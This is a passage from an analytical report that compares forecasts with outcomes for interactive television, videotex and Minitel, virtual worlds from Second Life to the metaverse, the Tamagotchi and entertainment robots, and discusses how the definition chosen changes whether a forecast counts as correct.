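| Time Warner: 7.65 million homes | 1998 | None; the network had closed | No value |
| GTE: up to 60% of households | 2003 | 7% to 26% could order video on demand | 2.3 to 8 |
| Myers: up to $28 billion | 2006 | No matching series | 3.6 against Myers's own later forecast |
| Myers: $7.7 billion | 2006 | No matching series | Unknown |
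| Forrester: $25 billion in new revenue | 2005 | No matching series | Unknown |
| Forrester: $17 billion from advertisers | 2005 | About $50 million for video on demand alone | 340, but other formats are missing |
| Forrester: 65 million homes able to interact with video | 2005 | 29.8 million with video on demand, end of 2006 | About 2.2, but other formats are missing |
| Forrester: 53 million recorder users | 2005 | 18.7 million homes, end of 2006 | At least 2.8 if users are homes |

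### What the sceptics counted

Some forecasters expected little adoption. In June 1993, the consulting firm SRI International published a study sponsored by 50 media companies. SRI forecast that fewer than 2 million US households would subscribe to video on demand in 1997, and that no home application except games would reach more than 10% of households by then. The Wall Street Journal called the study a "freak show", according to Flower. SRI was right about video on demand, which in 1997 had hardly got beyond trials of a few thousand homes. But the forecast was easy to meet because its ceiling was hundreds of times the number of homes in the Orlando trial. The 10% forecast is harder to judge because its accuracy depends on whether going online counted as an application.

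Forrester was also sceptical at this stage. In a report that Wired quoted in 1995, now in the Elon University database, it estimated that a system like Orlando's would cost $1,700 or more per home and take 10 to 15 years to earn that back. It concluded that interactivity would reach the home mainly through the PC and the Internet. Florida Trend cites a lower Forrester estimate from late 1994 of $1,200 per household for a typical cable company. It also cites studies by Hewlett-Packard and others that found cable customers would pay about $10 a month extra for interactive features.

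Forrester may not have used that figure, but dividing the cost per home by $10 a month roughly reproduces its range of payback times:

| Cost per home | Years to recover it at $10 a month |
|---|---|
| $800 to $950 (Time Warner's early estimate) | 6.7 to 7.9 |
| $1,200 (Forrester, late 1994) | 10 |
| $1,700 (Forrester, quoted in 1995) | 14.2 |
| $4,500 (the Orlando box alone) | 37.5 |

This calculation is generous to the cable companies because it assumes that every equipped home subscribes and never cancels, and it leaves out interest, film rights and running costs. Even so, on Time Warner's own estimate, the equipment would have needed to last about seven years without replacement, at a time when computer prices were halving roughly every 18 months.

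Forrester compared the cost of serving a home with the revenue it would bring in and asked what else could do the same job, which the company forecasts did not do. Forrester's Emily Green observed that people on the Internet were discovering "they don't have to pay for anything", so a free rival was pushing down what television companies could charge. Time Warner's case rested mostly on falling equipment costs, which was a sound forecast about computers but left out the revenue from each home.

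The Canadian service Videoway fits Forrester's calculations. It charged under $10 a month, with no equipment to buy, and signed up more than 230,000 households in Montreal and Quebec City, over 20% of the cable homes it could reach. They used it for an average of 13 hours a week. Its owner still cut it back in 1996, because it took up four channels that could earn money in other ways. People would use interactive television at the right price, but it was difficult to supply at that price.

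Some sceptics had a stake in the outcome. The chairman of Blockbuster, which rented out videotapes, was right that it would be "a long time before the average family has it", but that prediction also suited his business. Serious advocates of the opposing view included Ed Horowitz of the media company Viacom, who argued in 1995 that interactive services would centre on the television set rather than the PC, and might grow out of networked games (recorded by Elon University).

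Forrester's later overestimate also shows that a firm's reputation is little guarantee of accuracy. Five years after getting the economics right, the company forecast tens of billions of dollars for interactive television. Its analyst Josh Bernoff contrasted the new forecast with the "hallucinations" of the early 1990s. Optimism was more justified by then, since recorders and digital boxes were already on sale. But the new figures depended on viewers changing how they shopped and on networks and cable operators agreeing on technical standards by 2003.

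### Right but early

*FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later*, written for Next TV by a former executive of Time Warner's interactive division, defends the Orlando trial as the proving ground for services that became commonplace. By late 2004, Time Warner Cable had 4.6 million digital subscribers, 1.4 million video-on-demand subscribers, and more than 700,000 recorders in homes. The average on-demand customer used the service 24 times a month.

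Costs did fall as the engineers expected. At Myers's conference, the investor Gary Lauder put the cost of a video server at $350 per simultaneous stream, or $35 per subscriber if no more than a tenth of subscribers watched at once. The computers in Orlando had cost $1,125 per home. When Time Warner launched video on demand in Los Angeles, it charged $6.95 a month for on-demand programmes from premium channels such as HBO, according to Next TV's *Time Warner's VOD in L.A*. This was finally below the $10 that customers had named in the 1990s.

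Forrester's *Comcast Hosts VOD Upfront* reported in 2006 that over 70% of Comcast's digital customers watched something on demand each month. Bolden's *Web Video Steals Some VOD Thunder* reported that 60% of digital subscribers across the industry used video on demand that year, up from 50% in 2005.

Defending the forecasts as "right but early" mixes up two claims. One is that people will adopt a specific product, defined by its network, the kind of company that provides it and the box that delivers it. The other is that people will use a function, such as choosing a film at home and watching it at once, or shopping and banking without going out. A scorer should judge these claims separately because one can fail while the other succeeds.

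| Forecast | Timing error for the product | Timing error for the function, by any route |
|---|---|---|
| Time Warner: 85% of subscribers by 1998 | Infinite; the network never returned | At least 6 years; on-demand subscriptions were still at 1.4 million in late 2004 |
| GTE: up to 60% of households by 2003 | At least 3 years, counting video on demand | At most 3 years for shopping, banking and information; about 65% of households had Internet access at the end of 2006 |
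| Forrester: 65 million homes able to interact with video by 2005 | At least 1 year, counting video on demand | At least 1 year; 55.6 million homes had broadband at the end of 2006 |
| Forrester: $17 billion from advertisers in 2005 | Unknown; about $50 million for video on demand that year | At least 1 year; online advertising took $3.9 billion in the first quarter of 2006 |

GTE's forecast shows the largest difference. Most American homes did get an electronic shopping centre close to the date GTE gave, but on a computer. The advertising money Forrester forecast also went online. Advertisers wanted to reach chosen individuals and see who responded, and by early 2006 they were spending at a rate of nearly $16 billion a year on online advertising. An investor who bought shares in interactive television because of either forecast would have lost money despite being right about the public.

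Television kept more of the business in films and programmes. The networks were putting their best shows on the web by 2006, and TVWeek reported more than 60 million episode starts on ABC's site since September 2006. But Comcast alone logged nearly 2 billion on-demand sessions that year, so most on-demand viewing probably still went through cable boxes. Streaming services such as Netflix later took over much of this viewing and brought it back to the television set. Forrester's 1996 verdict that the Full Service Network was "not practical for real-world applications during this century" was correct for the period it covered, but its bet that people would watch films on the PC was only partly right.

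A forecast product can also arrive late and in a weaker form. The *Platform Status Report* (2015) from the IAB, an advertising trade body, reports that 75% of US television households were exposed to some kind of interactive television advertising. If exposure is enough to make a home interactive, Forrester's forecast of 65 million interactive homes came true no more than ten years late. But a household can be exposed to an interactive advertisement without interacting with it.

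Scoring by function can make any forecast count as correct if the function is described loosely enough. In 1995, Americans were already spending $18 billion a year on renting and buying videos. Anyone with a video recorder and a rental card could choose a film and when to watch it, so "films when you want them" had come true before Time Warner promised it. For a fair score, the scorer has to define the function before looking at the outcome, including what the user no longer has to do (here, leave the house) and roughly what it costs.

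### Videotex and Minitel

The same split between product and function appeared a decade earlier with videotex, which sent pages of text and simple graphics over telephone lines to a television or a small terminal. AT&T and the newspaper publisher Knight Ridder launched a videotex service called Viewtron in southern Florida in 1983. Its terminal cost $900 at first and soon $600, and AT&T sold only a few thousand. The partners shut the service down in 1986 after spending more than $50 million.

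Six forecasts from the early and mid-1980s had a median of about 9 million US households using videotex by 1990. About 1 million subscribed, so the median forecast was about nine times the actual number, a log error of 2.2. Even that 1 million was partly the result of a change in definition, because promoters had first excluded plain-text services such as CompuServe from videotex, then included them once the graphical services struggled. The web later did most of what videotex had promised, as it did with GTE's shopping centre.

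France got a different result by giving the terminals away. From 1983 its state telephone service offered households a free Minitel terminal, worth about $167, if they gave up their paper telephone directory. The directory on the screen was free, and other services cost about $10 an hour. By early 1990, 5 million of the free terminals were in French homes, and people used them for messages, news, banking, travel bookings and sexual chat. The subsidies came to more than $1 billion. Minitel was a success and lasted well into the age of the web, but use was low for the number of terminals installed. In the early 1990s average use was less than three minutes a day, and a tenth of the terminals accounted for half of all use.

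## Virtual world forecasts from Second Life to the metaverse

Forecasts of virtual worlds came in two waves about fifteen years apart. The first followed press attention to Second Life in 2006 and 2007, and the second followed Facebook's change of name to Meta in 2021. The research firm Gartner made a widely repeated forecast in each wave, so comparing them may show whether the firm learned from the first.

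### Gartner's 80%

In April 2007, Gartner predicted that 80% of active Internet users would have a "second life" in the virtual world by the end of 2011. UgoTrade's *Developing Worlds, Virtual and Real* (2007) gives a fuller wording, which also covers Fortune 500 companies and specifies that the second life would not necessarily be in Second Life. Walk (2007), in *Gartner Gets an Avatar*, called the forecast "a pretty big statement" but didn't think it was hyperbole, because Gaia Online and Club Penguin were growing so fast. Walk had worked at Linden Lab and claims to have coined the name Second Life.

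Others found the number "way off the mark". When UgoTrade's author raised it with Steve Prentice, the Gartner analyst behind it, Prentice replied that things always happen sooner than people think. Over the previous decade, however, interactive television had repeatedly failed to arrive as soon as forecast.

The rest of the announcement was more careful than the headline. According to iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*, Prentice warned that growth was "lower than it appears" and that non-game worlds still had few users. Gartner told companies to limit their spending and to expect no profit inside most virtual worlds for three years. A company that followed this advice would have lost little, whether or not the 80% forecast came true.

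A much lower figure of 50 to 60 million people also circulated. Writers Write's *Gartner Says 50 Million in Virtual Worlds by 2011* (2007) attributes it to Gartner in its headline, but to an article on the technology site GigaOm in its text. It can't describe the same population as the 80% figure, because the whole world would then have had only 63 to 75 million active Internet users. It is probably a separate estimate, and it isn't clear who made it.

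The best source for the outcome is KZero, a research firm that added up registered accounts across virtual worlds. Creativeshed's *Registered Virtual Worlds Accounts* (2011) gives KZero's total for the second quarter of 2011 as 1.399 billion. Roughly 2 billion people were online by then, so Gartner's 80% would have been about 1.6 billion. Someone who counted each account as a separate person could have concluded that Gartner was nearly right.

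But children open accounts in several worlds and leave them open when they stop playing. NetFamilyNews' *Kids virtual worlds thriving* notes that a 10-year-old might play in Club Penguin, Poptropica and Minecraft on the same day. It quotes a very rough guess by Wagner James Au, who writes about virtual worlds, that 5% to 10% of the accounts in KZero's total represented separate people active each month.

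| Reading of "have a second life" | People in 2011 | Share of 2 billion Internet users | Forecast-to-outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every account is a different person | 1.4 billion | 70% | 1.1 |
| Ever registered, if each person had three accounts (an assumption) | 467 million | 23% | 3.4 |
| Active each month, Au's high guess | 140 million | 7% | 11 |
| Active each month, Au's low guess | 70 million | 3.5% | 23 |

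The word "have" fits the second row best, since a person can have a second life without visiting it every month. On that reading, Gartner's forecast was probably three or four times too high, though the ratio depends on how many accounts people held. If the GigaOm figure meant monthly users, it was too low but much closer, at 0.36 to 0.86 of the outcome.

### A billion accounts, seven years early

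In May 2008, Strategy Analytics (2008), another market research firm, forecast that 22% of the world's broadband users would register for a virtual world within ten years, for a total of nearly a billion registrants. It estimated that fewer than 10% of registrants were then becoming active users and expected that share to reach 27% by 2017. Together, these forecasts imply about 270 million active users.

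Unlike Gartner, Strategy Analytics separated people who sign up from people who come back. It was less clear about whether it was counting people or accounts. If a billion people were 22% of broadband users, there would have to be 4.5 billion broadband users, more than the number of people online in 2017. The firm either expected the Internet to grow faster than it did or counted some people more than once.

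SiliconANGLE's *1 Billion Virtual World Users. And They’re Mostly Pre-Teen Girls* (2010) reported from KZero's figures that registrations had reached a billion by October 2010, seven years before the forecast date of 2017. By mid-2011, the forecast was only 71% of actual registrations, making it one of the few interactive media forecasts that were clearly too low.

The active share didn't rise as forecast. Au's guess of 5% to 10% for 2011 is no higher than the 10% Strategy Analytics had reported three years earlier, whereas a steady climb to the forecast 27% would have brought it to about 14%. There seems to be no 2017 count that covers the same worlds, so the final share can't be checked. The implied 270 million active users may still have been about right. Reaching that total from Au's range would have required the number of active users to grow by 12% to 25% a year after 2011, which is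 quite possible. If it did, the firm forecast too few registrants and too high an active share, and the two errors cancelled out.

A year later, Strategy Analytics' *Microtransactions Expected to Grow to $17.3 billion by 2015* (2009) forecast that the market would grow by 23% a year and active users by 38%. If the 23% refers to registered users, the share who were active would double in six years, about the same pace as in the firm's earlier forecast. But the firm now expected much more revenue. In 2008 it had forecast that the whole services market would reach $8 billion after ten years, and it now expected small purchases alone to reach $17.3 billion two years sooner.

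Koster's *One BIIIiiiillion* reports that about half of the billion accounts were in worlds for children aged 10 to 15, such as Stardoll with 69 million and Club Penguin with 47 million. Habbo, for slightly older teenagers, had 175 million. The SiliconANGLE article took this to mean that over half of the users were girls aged 10 to 15, which the age bands alone don't support. Hypergrid Business' *Virtual world usage accelerates* (2011) reports that the same age group gained 652 million accounts in a quarter when all virtual worlds together gained 214 million. The 652 million must be the group's cumulative total, or 47% of all accounts.

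Second Life's average user was 36. *Virtual Worlds?* (Kelton, 2008), a hopeful article for university staff, reports that its residents rose from nearly 8 million to over 14 million in the year to June 2008. It adds that investors put more than $1 billion into virtual world companies in 2007. But *12th July 2007* (Willison, 2007) links to an estimate of about half a million monthly users, and Strategy Analytics put active users at about a million the next spring. Registrations had reached 27 million by mid-2011, while over roughly the same period Second Life fell from second to eighth place in Nielsen's ranking of PC games.

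### The 2008 expert canvassing

The Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked Internet experts and other interested people about a scenario for 2020 in which virtual worlds and augmented reality (computer information laid over a view of the real world) had become popular. In the full scenario, reproduced in Elon University's *The 2008 Survey* (2008), advanced organisations and individuals would need a presence in the "metaverse", a shared three-dimensional virtual space, or the "geoWeb", a detailed digital model of the physical world. Most well-equipped Internet users would spend some of their waking hours at least partly linked to either.

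Of the 578 experts, 55% mostly agreed, 30% mostly disagreed and 15% gave no answer. The figures for all 1,196 respondents were 56%, 31% and 13%, so expertise made almost no difference. These percentages show how many people agreed, not how likely they thought the scenario was. A person who thought it 60% likely and a person who was certain of it would both have ticked "mostly agreed".

The answers also weren't independent of Gartner, because the organisers gave respondents a short background note that ended with its 80% forecast, reworded to say that Internet users would have "virtual selves". Pew Research Center had already repeated the forecast in 2007 as a sign that social networks would move into the virtual world. Treating the survey as a second opinion in support of Gartner would therefore count some of Gartner's influence twice.

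The part about organisations was wrong. When the pandemic closed offices in 2020, most organisations moved their meetings to video calls rather than virtual worlds, and in 2022 Gartner still described the adoption of metaverse technologies as "nascent and fragmented". The part about individuals is too loosely worded to be proved wrong, because even a phone map that shows live traffic counts as an augmentation of the real world. One anonymous respondent foresaw this and called the scenario "accidentally right", giving city traffic as the example.

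Some dissenters had better reasons than the majority. One asked why anyone would bank in a 3-D world when an ordinary website was easier. Another pointed out that people had been making the same prediction since about 1994. A third thought adoption would reach at most 20% to 30% of people with good Internet access. The banking objection resembles Forrester's argument about interactive television, since both depend on whether something else could do the job.

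### Horizon Worlds

In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hoped that the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. That decade hasn't ended, and Zuckerberg didn't say how likely this was or how often a person had to visit to be counted.

Meta's own virtual world, Horizon Worlds, rarely had more than a few hundred thousand monthly users. From 300,000, it would have to grow about fivefold every year to reach a billion by 2031. But the hope of reaching a billion was for the metaverse as a whole, so other companies' worlds may count, and some of those are hundreds of times larger.

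Meta announced in March 2026 that it would close the virtual reality (VR) headset version of Horizon Worlds and keep only the mobile one. It planned to remove some worlds and events from its headset store by 31 March and end VR access on 15 June (Vjestica, 2026, *Meta is shutting down Horizon Worlds VR*). Within days, the company partly reversed the decision. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said existing games would stay available in VR for the "foreseeable future", but there would be no new ones (Engadget, *Meta isn't shutting down its VR metaverse after all*). Most of the company's effort still went to phones because, Bosworth said, most users and creators were already there (Road to VR, *Meta to Keep Existing 'Horizon Worlds' VR Experiences on Life Support*).

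Meta's metaverse division, Reality Labs, lost $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*. After it lost another $4.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) put the total since late 2020 at about $80 billion. One quarter later, Whitfield (2026), in *Reality Labs Lost $4.62 Billion in Q2*, put it at about $88 billion. The difference between these totals is larger than the quarter's loss, so at least one is loosely rounded. The division lost $4.13 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, which brings the total to between $89 billion and $92 billion.

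These losses are a poor measure of how far the metaverse failed because they include losses from Meta's smart glasses, which the company doesn't report separately and which, Whitfield notes, now get most of its attention. But they show that a forecaster's willingness to spend money on a forecast is weak evidence that it will come true.

### An hour a day, strictly and generously

In February 2022, Gartner (2022) forecast that by 2026, 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse to work, shop, study, socialise or be entertained. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, that would be about 2.1 billion people.

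The result depends on what counts as the metaverse. Gartner defined it as a collective virtual shared space that merges enhanced physical and digital reality, persists over time, and offers immersive experiences on any device. The firm expected activities then spread across separate environments to move "eventually" into a single one, where people would pay with digital currencies. On a strict reading, no such space exists, so the outcome is zero and the ratio of forecast to outcome is undefined. If Horizon Worlds counts as the metaverse, and all 300,000 of its monthly users spent an hour there every day, the forecast was about 7,000 times too high.

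The same text also supports a more generous scoring. It allows any device, so phones count, and its list of purposes ends in "and/or entertainment", so games alone are enough. Roblox, a platform where people build games and play them together as avatars, is then the obvious candidate. But many of its games run in sessions that end when the players leave, so counting them still means relaxing the persistence requirement.

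Roblox had 123 million daily users and 29 billion hours of use in the second quarter of 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox revenue rises 36% Y/Y* (2026).

1. Divide 29 billion hours by the quarter's 91 days, which gives about 319 million hours a day.
2. Divide that by 123 million daily users, which gives 2.6 hours each. The average is well over Gartner's hour, although some users certainly spent less.
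3. Divide 123 million by 8.3 billion people, which gives 1.5%. This is the most that Roblox alone could contribute, even if every daily user stayed for an hour.
4. Add other game worlds, such as Minecraft and Fortnite. Suppose that together they have three times as many daily users as Roblox, which is a deliberately high guess. With no overlap the total is 492 million people, or 5.9%.
5. Allow for overlap. If a third of the people in the other worlds also use Roblox, the total falls to 369 million, or 4.4%.

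Overlap between worlds can also help the forecast, because someone who spends 40 minutes in each of two worlds reaches the hour only if the two times are added together. But this isn't enough to make the forecast correct. Even if Roblox's 319 million daily hours were divided at exactly one hour per person, they would cover only 3.8% of the world's population.

| What counts as the metaverse | People in 2026, at most | Share of the world | Forecast-to-outcome ratio |
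|---|---|---|---|
| The single shared space Gartner defined | None | 0% | No value |
| Horizon Worlds | About 300,000 | 0.004% | About 7,000 |
| Roblox | 123 million | 1.5% | 17 |
| Roblox and other game worlds, a third overlapping (assumed) | 369 million | 4.4% | 5.6 |
| Roblox and other game worlds, no overlap (assumed) | 492 million | 5.9% | 4.2 |
| Meta's apps, including Facebook and Instagram | 3.64 billion | 44% | 0.57 |

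The timing of the count makes little difference. Takahashi (2026) reports that Roblox recovered to 138 million daily users in the third quarter, or 1.7% of the world's population, still below the 152 million of a year earlier (*Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%*). For game worlds together to reach 25%, the others would need nearly two billion daily users who don't use Roblox, or about 14 more platforms of its size with no users in common.

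The fairest generous score is the one for game worlds, on which the forecast was at least four times too high. The last row uses a broader definition, which counts Facebook as a collective virtual shared space. Under that definition, Gartner's 25% came true if a little over half of the daily users of Meta's apps spend an hour a day on them. But those apps already had billions of users when the forecast was published in February 2022, and Gartner can't have meant a definition that made its forecast largely true that day.

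In the same announcement, Gartner also forecast that 30% of organisations would have products and services "ready for metaverse" by 2026. Nobody can judge this forecast, because the announcement gives no test of readiness.

### What changed between the waves

| | Gartner, April 2007 | Gartner, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 80% of active Internet users | 25% of people |
| Number of people implied | About 1.6 billion | About 2.1 billion |
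| Use required | To have a "second life" | At least an hour a day |
| Time allowed | Under five years | Four to five years |
| Advice to companies | Limit spending until the worlds mature | Avoid investing heavily in one metaverse |

The 2022 forecast was better written because it specified a minimum amount of use and included a definition, so two scorers who disagree can at least see why. It still didn't specify a data source.

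This prediction was bolder than the first. It covered 25% of all people rather than 80% of Internet users, which meant more people in total, and it required them to visit every day. Gartner again allowed less than five years.

In 2007, according to Writers Write, Gartner also thought market pressure would probably merge the existing worlds into a smaller number of open ones, where people could carry their avatars and possessions from one to another. This had some basis, as Kelton reports that IBM and Linden Lab announced in July 2008 that they had moved avatars from a Second Life test system into a world running on OpenSim, a separate open-source program. Fifteen years after the first forecast, Gartner still expected separate environments to merge. The companies that own them have reasons to keep them apart, since each earns money from purchases that users can't take elsewhere.

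Microsoft's post *Gartner* reports the firm's finding that nine in ten corporate virtual worlds fail within 18 months because companies focus on the technology instead of the people using it. It also reports that Gartner expected about 70% of organisations to have virtual worlds by 2012. In June 2008, Gartner (2008) quoted Prentice recommending virtual worlds to most enterprises for internal use. The firm treated the early failures as mistakes that later companies would avoid rather than as evidence of low demand.

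### Who used virtual worlds

Virtual worlds as a whole have not plainly failed. *Roblox* (TSOH Investment Research, 2026) puts use of the platform at about 135 billion hours over a year, only 30% less than Netflix. Roblox told its shareholders that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use it every day, according to *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026). If most of them stay for an hour, Gartner's 25% was roughly right for American teenagers. *Roblox wants to grow up* (CUNY, 2025) reports the company's claim that half of US children under 16 play Roblox. Roblox has an interest in making both of these shares look large, but even 15% of teenagers using it every day would be a lot for one platform.

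The first wave had the same pattern, with about half of all accounts in worlds for children aged 10 to 15. In both waves, the users were mainly young people who came to play with their friends, while forecasters had mostly described adults who would work, shop and attend classes as avatars. Prentice had insisted that virtual worlds were not games, and so disregarded the part of the market that grew most.

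In 2007, a forecaster could have predicted that a quarter of teenagers in rich countries would visit a game world every day within twenty years. That would have been a good forecast, but of little use to the banks and retailers paying for advice about Second Life. It would also have been a poor guide to profits. Roblox lost $230 million in the third quarter of 2026, and TSOH notes that its daily users had fallen year on year for the first time.

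Roblox expects its players to stay and spend more as they grow up. It has had some success, since Game World Observer reports that users over 13 made up 67% of the daily audience in late 2025. But the company also plans to advertise to attract players over 18. In the second quarter of 2026, it had 22 million daily users of all ages in the United States and Canada, about 6% of the population. The children who played Club Penguin and Stardoll in 2010 are now around 30, and few of them can be among Roblox's daily users, though some may play in other worlds.

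## Virtual pet and robot pet forecasts and what happened

A virtual pet needs no network and no other users, so it can spread within weeks. The most important forecasts for the Tamagotchi were the production plans of its maker, the Japanese toy company Bandai. A plan to make a million toys is a forecast that customers will buy a million, and the company loses money if it makes too many or too few.

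### Too few Tamagotchis, then too many

Bandai released the Tamagotchi in Japan on 23 November 1996 and expected to sell 300,000 by the end of the year. It sold about 450,000 and ran out, according to *Controlling Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chain by BANDAI Co* (2022). The forecast was therefore at most 67% of demand, since the sales figure excludes people who wanted one but couldn't buy it.

Bandai then greatly expanded its factories and began selling Tamagotchis worldwide in May 1997. By March 1999 it had sold 40 million. Automaton's *Tamagotchi caused Bandai to lose 6 billion yen* gives about the same total for the spring of 1998, with half of the sales in Japan. If both dates are right, hardly anyone bought a Tamagotchi between them. Shops returned boxes of unsold toys, and Bandai disposed of more than 2.5 million.

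If the 40 million figure counts sales to customers, Bandai made at least 42.5 million toys, only 6% more than it sold. Few forecasts of interactive media have been that accurate. But the surplus arrived when demand had almost disappeared, so Bandai's plan, though close over the product's whole life, was badly wrong for its final months.

Accounts of how much this cost Bandai differ. Automaton, drawing on a Japanese television programme, puts the loss from overproduction at 6 billion yen. The 2022 chapter reports an after-tax loss of 16 billion yen. According to GameSpot's *Tamagotchi Eggs Go Bad*, written when Bandai announced its figures, the larger number was a special loss for 1998/99 from restructuring the company's operations. Bandai also changed its forecast for the parent company's net result from a profit of 3.5 billion yen to a loss of 14.5 billion, only partly because of unsold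 Tamagotchis.

The 6 billion yen stock loss is a better measure of the forecasting error than the 16 billion yen special loss, which is the cost of reorganising the company. The two figures can't be safely added, because the special loss may already include some of the stock loss. The stock loss probably also covers more than the 2.5 million scrapped toys, since it comes to 2,400 yen per toy, or about $20 at the time, when American shops were selling Tamagotchis for $10.

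### Phantom demand

Bandai had orders for the Tamagotchis it made, but many customers, eager to get one, had placed reservations at several shops. Such duplicate orders, known as phantom demand, mislead manufacturers.

1. The shops have sold out, and 100,000 people still want one toy each. Each person reserves it at three shops and plans to buy from whichever gets it first.
2. The shops can't see each other's lists. Together they order 300,000 toys.
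3. The factory makes 25,000 toys a month, so it appears to have a year of work ahead. The manufacturer decides to raise output to 100,000 a month, which takes three months to arrange.
4. During those three months, the factory delivers 75,000 toys. Those buyers are satisfied, but they don't bother to cancel their other reservations. The shops still have 225,000 orders outstanding, although only 25,000 people are waiting.
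5. In the fourth month, the enlarged factory makes 100,000 toys. Customers buy 25,000 and the other 75,000 go unsold. If the manufacturer keeps trusting the order book, it will make another 125,000 that nobody wants.

A forecast based on the order book in step 2 is three times the true figure, a log error of 1.10, even though every reservation came from a real customer. The old factory would have served everyone by the end of the fourth month, so the manufacturer never needed the new capacity it paid for.

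If buyers do cancel their duplicate orders promptly, the error shows up sooner but looks more alarming. Each toy sold removes three orders from the order book, so the manufacturer may think the public has suddenly lost interest.

Higuchi and Troutt (2004), in *Dynamic simulation of the supply chain for a short life cycle product*, simulated the Tamagotchi case with a model that linked the market, retailers and factory. They wanted to see how a short product life interacts with the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand become larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. They trace Bandai's path from boom to bust, which took 24 months, to an imprudent decision to expand. Expanding is especially risky when a product's life is short because the new capacity may be ready only when interest is fading.

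Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, found that suppliers who can add capacity quickly suffer less, because a shorter shortage gives buyers less reason to inflate their orders. But fast expansion is expensive and still leaves spare capacity, so Goncalves recommends acting on demand as well as supply. In the example, a non-refundable deposit would have stopped most people from reserving three toys.

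Bandai's surplus also had causes besides phantom demand. Automaton reports that poor communication within Bandai led it to keep designing and making new series while unsold stock was coming back to its warehouses. Copycat pets, which were often cheaper and had more features, probably took some of its foreign sales.

### Forecasts of entertainment robots

*World Robotics*, an annual survey by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), first covered service robots in its 1999 edition. It forecast a combined total of 1,000 entertainment robots and robots of a few other new kinds for 1999 to 2002. Sony then sold 5,000 of its AIBO robot dogs in four days in June 1999, at $2,500 each, and the 3,000 for Japan sold out in 20 minutes, according to *AIBO* (Pransky, 2001).

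The failure is slightly more understandable than it sounds. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000), a summary of the same edition, says the projections left out low-end entertainment robots, which "might be estimated at several hundred thousand". The survey therefore acknowledged cheap toys, but its forecast had no place for an expensive one that many people would want. But the summary includes orders for the first half of 1999, so the survey must have been finished after the first AIBOs had sold out, and its forecast was already wrong when it was published.

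The 2004 edition forecast about 2.5 million entertainment robots. Dautenhahn, Woods and colleagues, in *What is a Robot Companion*, interpreted this as the number in homes by 2007, up from 137,000 at the time. CBS News' *U.N. Predicts Boom In Robot Labor* put the starting number at 692,000. The forecast implies eighteenfold growth from the lower number but less than fourfold from the higher one.

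The higher number is more likely to be correct. It fits both the several hundred thousand cheap robots that the 1999 edition mentioned and the next year's total. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) reports that more than 900,000 entertainment robots had been sold by the end of 2004. The 137,000 figure is close to AIBO's own sales, so it may count only advanced robots.

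There are two reasons for caution. First, CBS News swapped the survey's figures for robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners, so its report isn't fully reliable. Second, sales of a single toy, Robosapien, could have closed the gap between 137,000 and 900,000 in one year. The radio-controlled humanoid went on sale in February 2004 and had sold about 600,000 units by November, according to the Taipei Times (2004).

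It is also unclear whether the forecast of 2.5 million entertainment robots was a running total or only new sales. New Atlas' *U.N. releases World Robotics 2004 survey* (2004) says only that the market "is forecasted at about 2.5 million units". *IFR/UNECE 2004 World Robotics survey* (2005) specifies new units added between 2004 and 2007 for household robots such as vacuum cleaners, so the entertainment robot figure probably also means new sales.

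IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) reports that about 2.8 million entertainment robots had actually been sold by the end of 2008. That date comes from its chart. The heading has "up to end 2009", which must be wrong because the edition was published in 2009. The table uses 692,000 as the baseline.

| Edition | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast-to-outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1,000 entertainment and similar robots, 1999–2002 | At least 15,000 AIBOs from the first two sales | At most 0.07 |
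| 1999 | "Possibly" close to 500,000 robot vacuum cleaners, 1999–2002 | At most about 210,000 household robots in use by the end of 2002 | At least 2.4 |
| 2004, read as a running total | 2.5 million entertainment robots by the end of 2007 | 2.8 million sold by the end of 2008 | At least 0.9 |
| 2004, read as new sales | 2.5 million entertainment robots, 2004–2007 | 2.1 million in 2004–2008, a year longer | At least 1.2 |
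| 2005 | 2.5 million entertainment robots, 2005–2008 | At most 1.9 million | At least 1.3 |
| 2005 | 4.5 million household robots, 2005–2008 | About 3.2 million | 1.4 |
| 2007 | 1.34 million household robots, 2007–2010 | About 1.6 million vacuum cleaners in 2007 and 2008 alone | At most 0.9 |

The 2005 forecast of entertainment robots is the easiest to score because the starting point, forecast and outcome all come from the same survey. It was about a third too high, which is a small error for this field. UNECE warned that many companies hadn't supplied data and that its counts were probably well below true sales. If the same companies failed to report throughout, the missing data would have lowered both the forecast and the outcome.

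Of the two household forecasts in the last two rows, the earlier was too high and the later was too low. The 2007 edition, which *The robots are coming!* (Bendien, 2008) reproduces, cut the forecast by more than two thirds. Robot vacuum cleaners then passed the new four-year total in two years.

### The right number through a different product

The 2.5 million figure is weak evidence that the 2004 edition foresaw the rise of the robot pet. Sony sold only about 150,000 AIBOs, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million entertainment robots. Most of the rest were cheap toys, and some had little in common with a pet. Owners operated Robosapien by remote control, whereas an AIBO moved about by itself and became less active if its owner ignored it.

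The survey did forecast that most of the 2.5 million robots would be "very low cost". However, it also valued them at over $4 billion, or $1,600 each, which contradicts that description. Even if the cheap robots had been free and all the others had cost as much as an AIBO, 64% of the total would have had to be the expensive kind.

The revenue forecast was also much less accurate. If we guess that all 150,000 AIBOs sold for $2,500 each and the other 2.65 million robots sold for $100 each, sales totaled $640 million over about ten years. The survey had forecast more than six times that amount for four years.

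The product category reached the forecast number, but most buyers did not get the function of a pet from what they bought. The opposite happened with interactive television, where people adopted the function through another product. How useful the forecast was depended on who used it. It would have helped a supplier of small electric motors, but Sony could have taken it as a reason to expect a large market for AIBO, and a psychologist would have greatly overestimated how many people were living with a robot companion.

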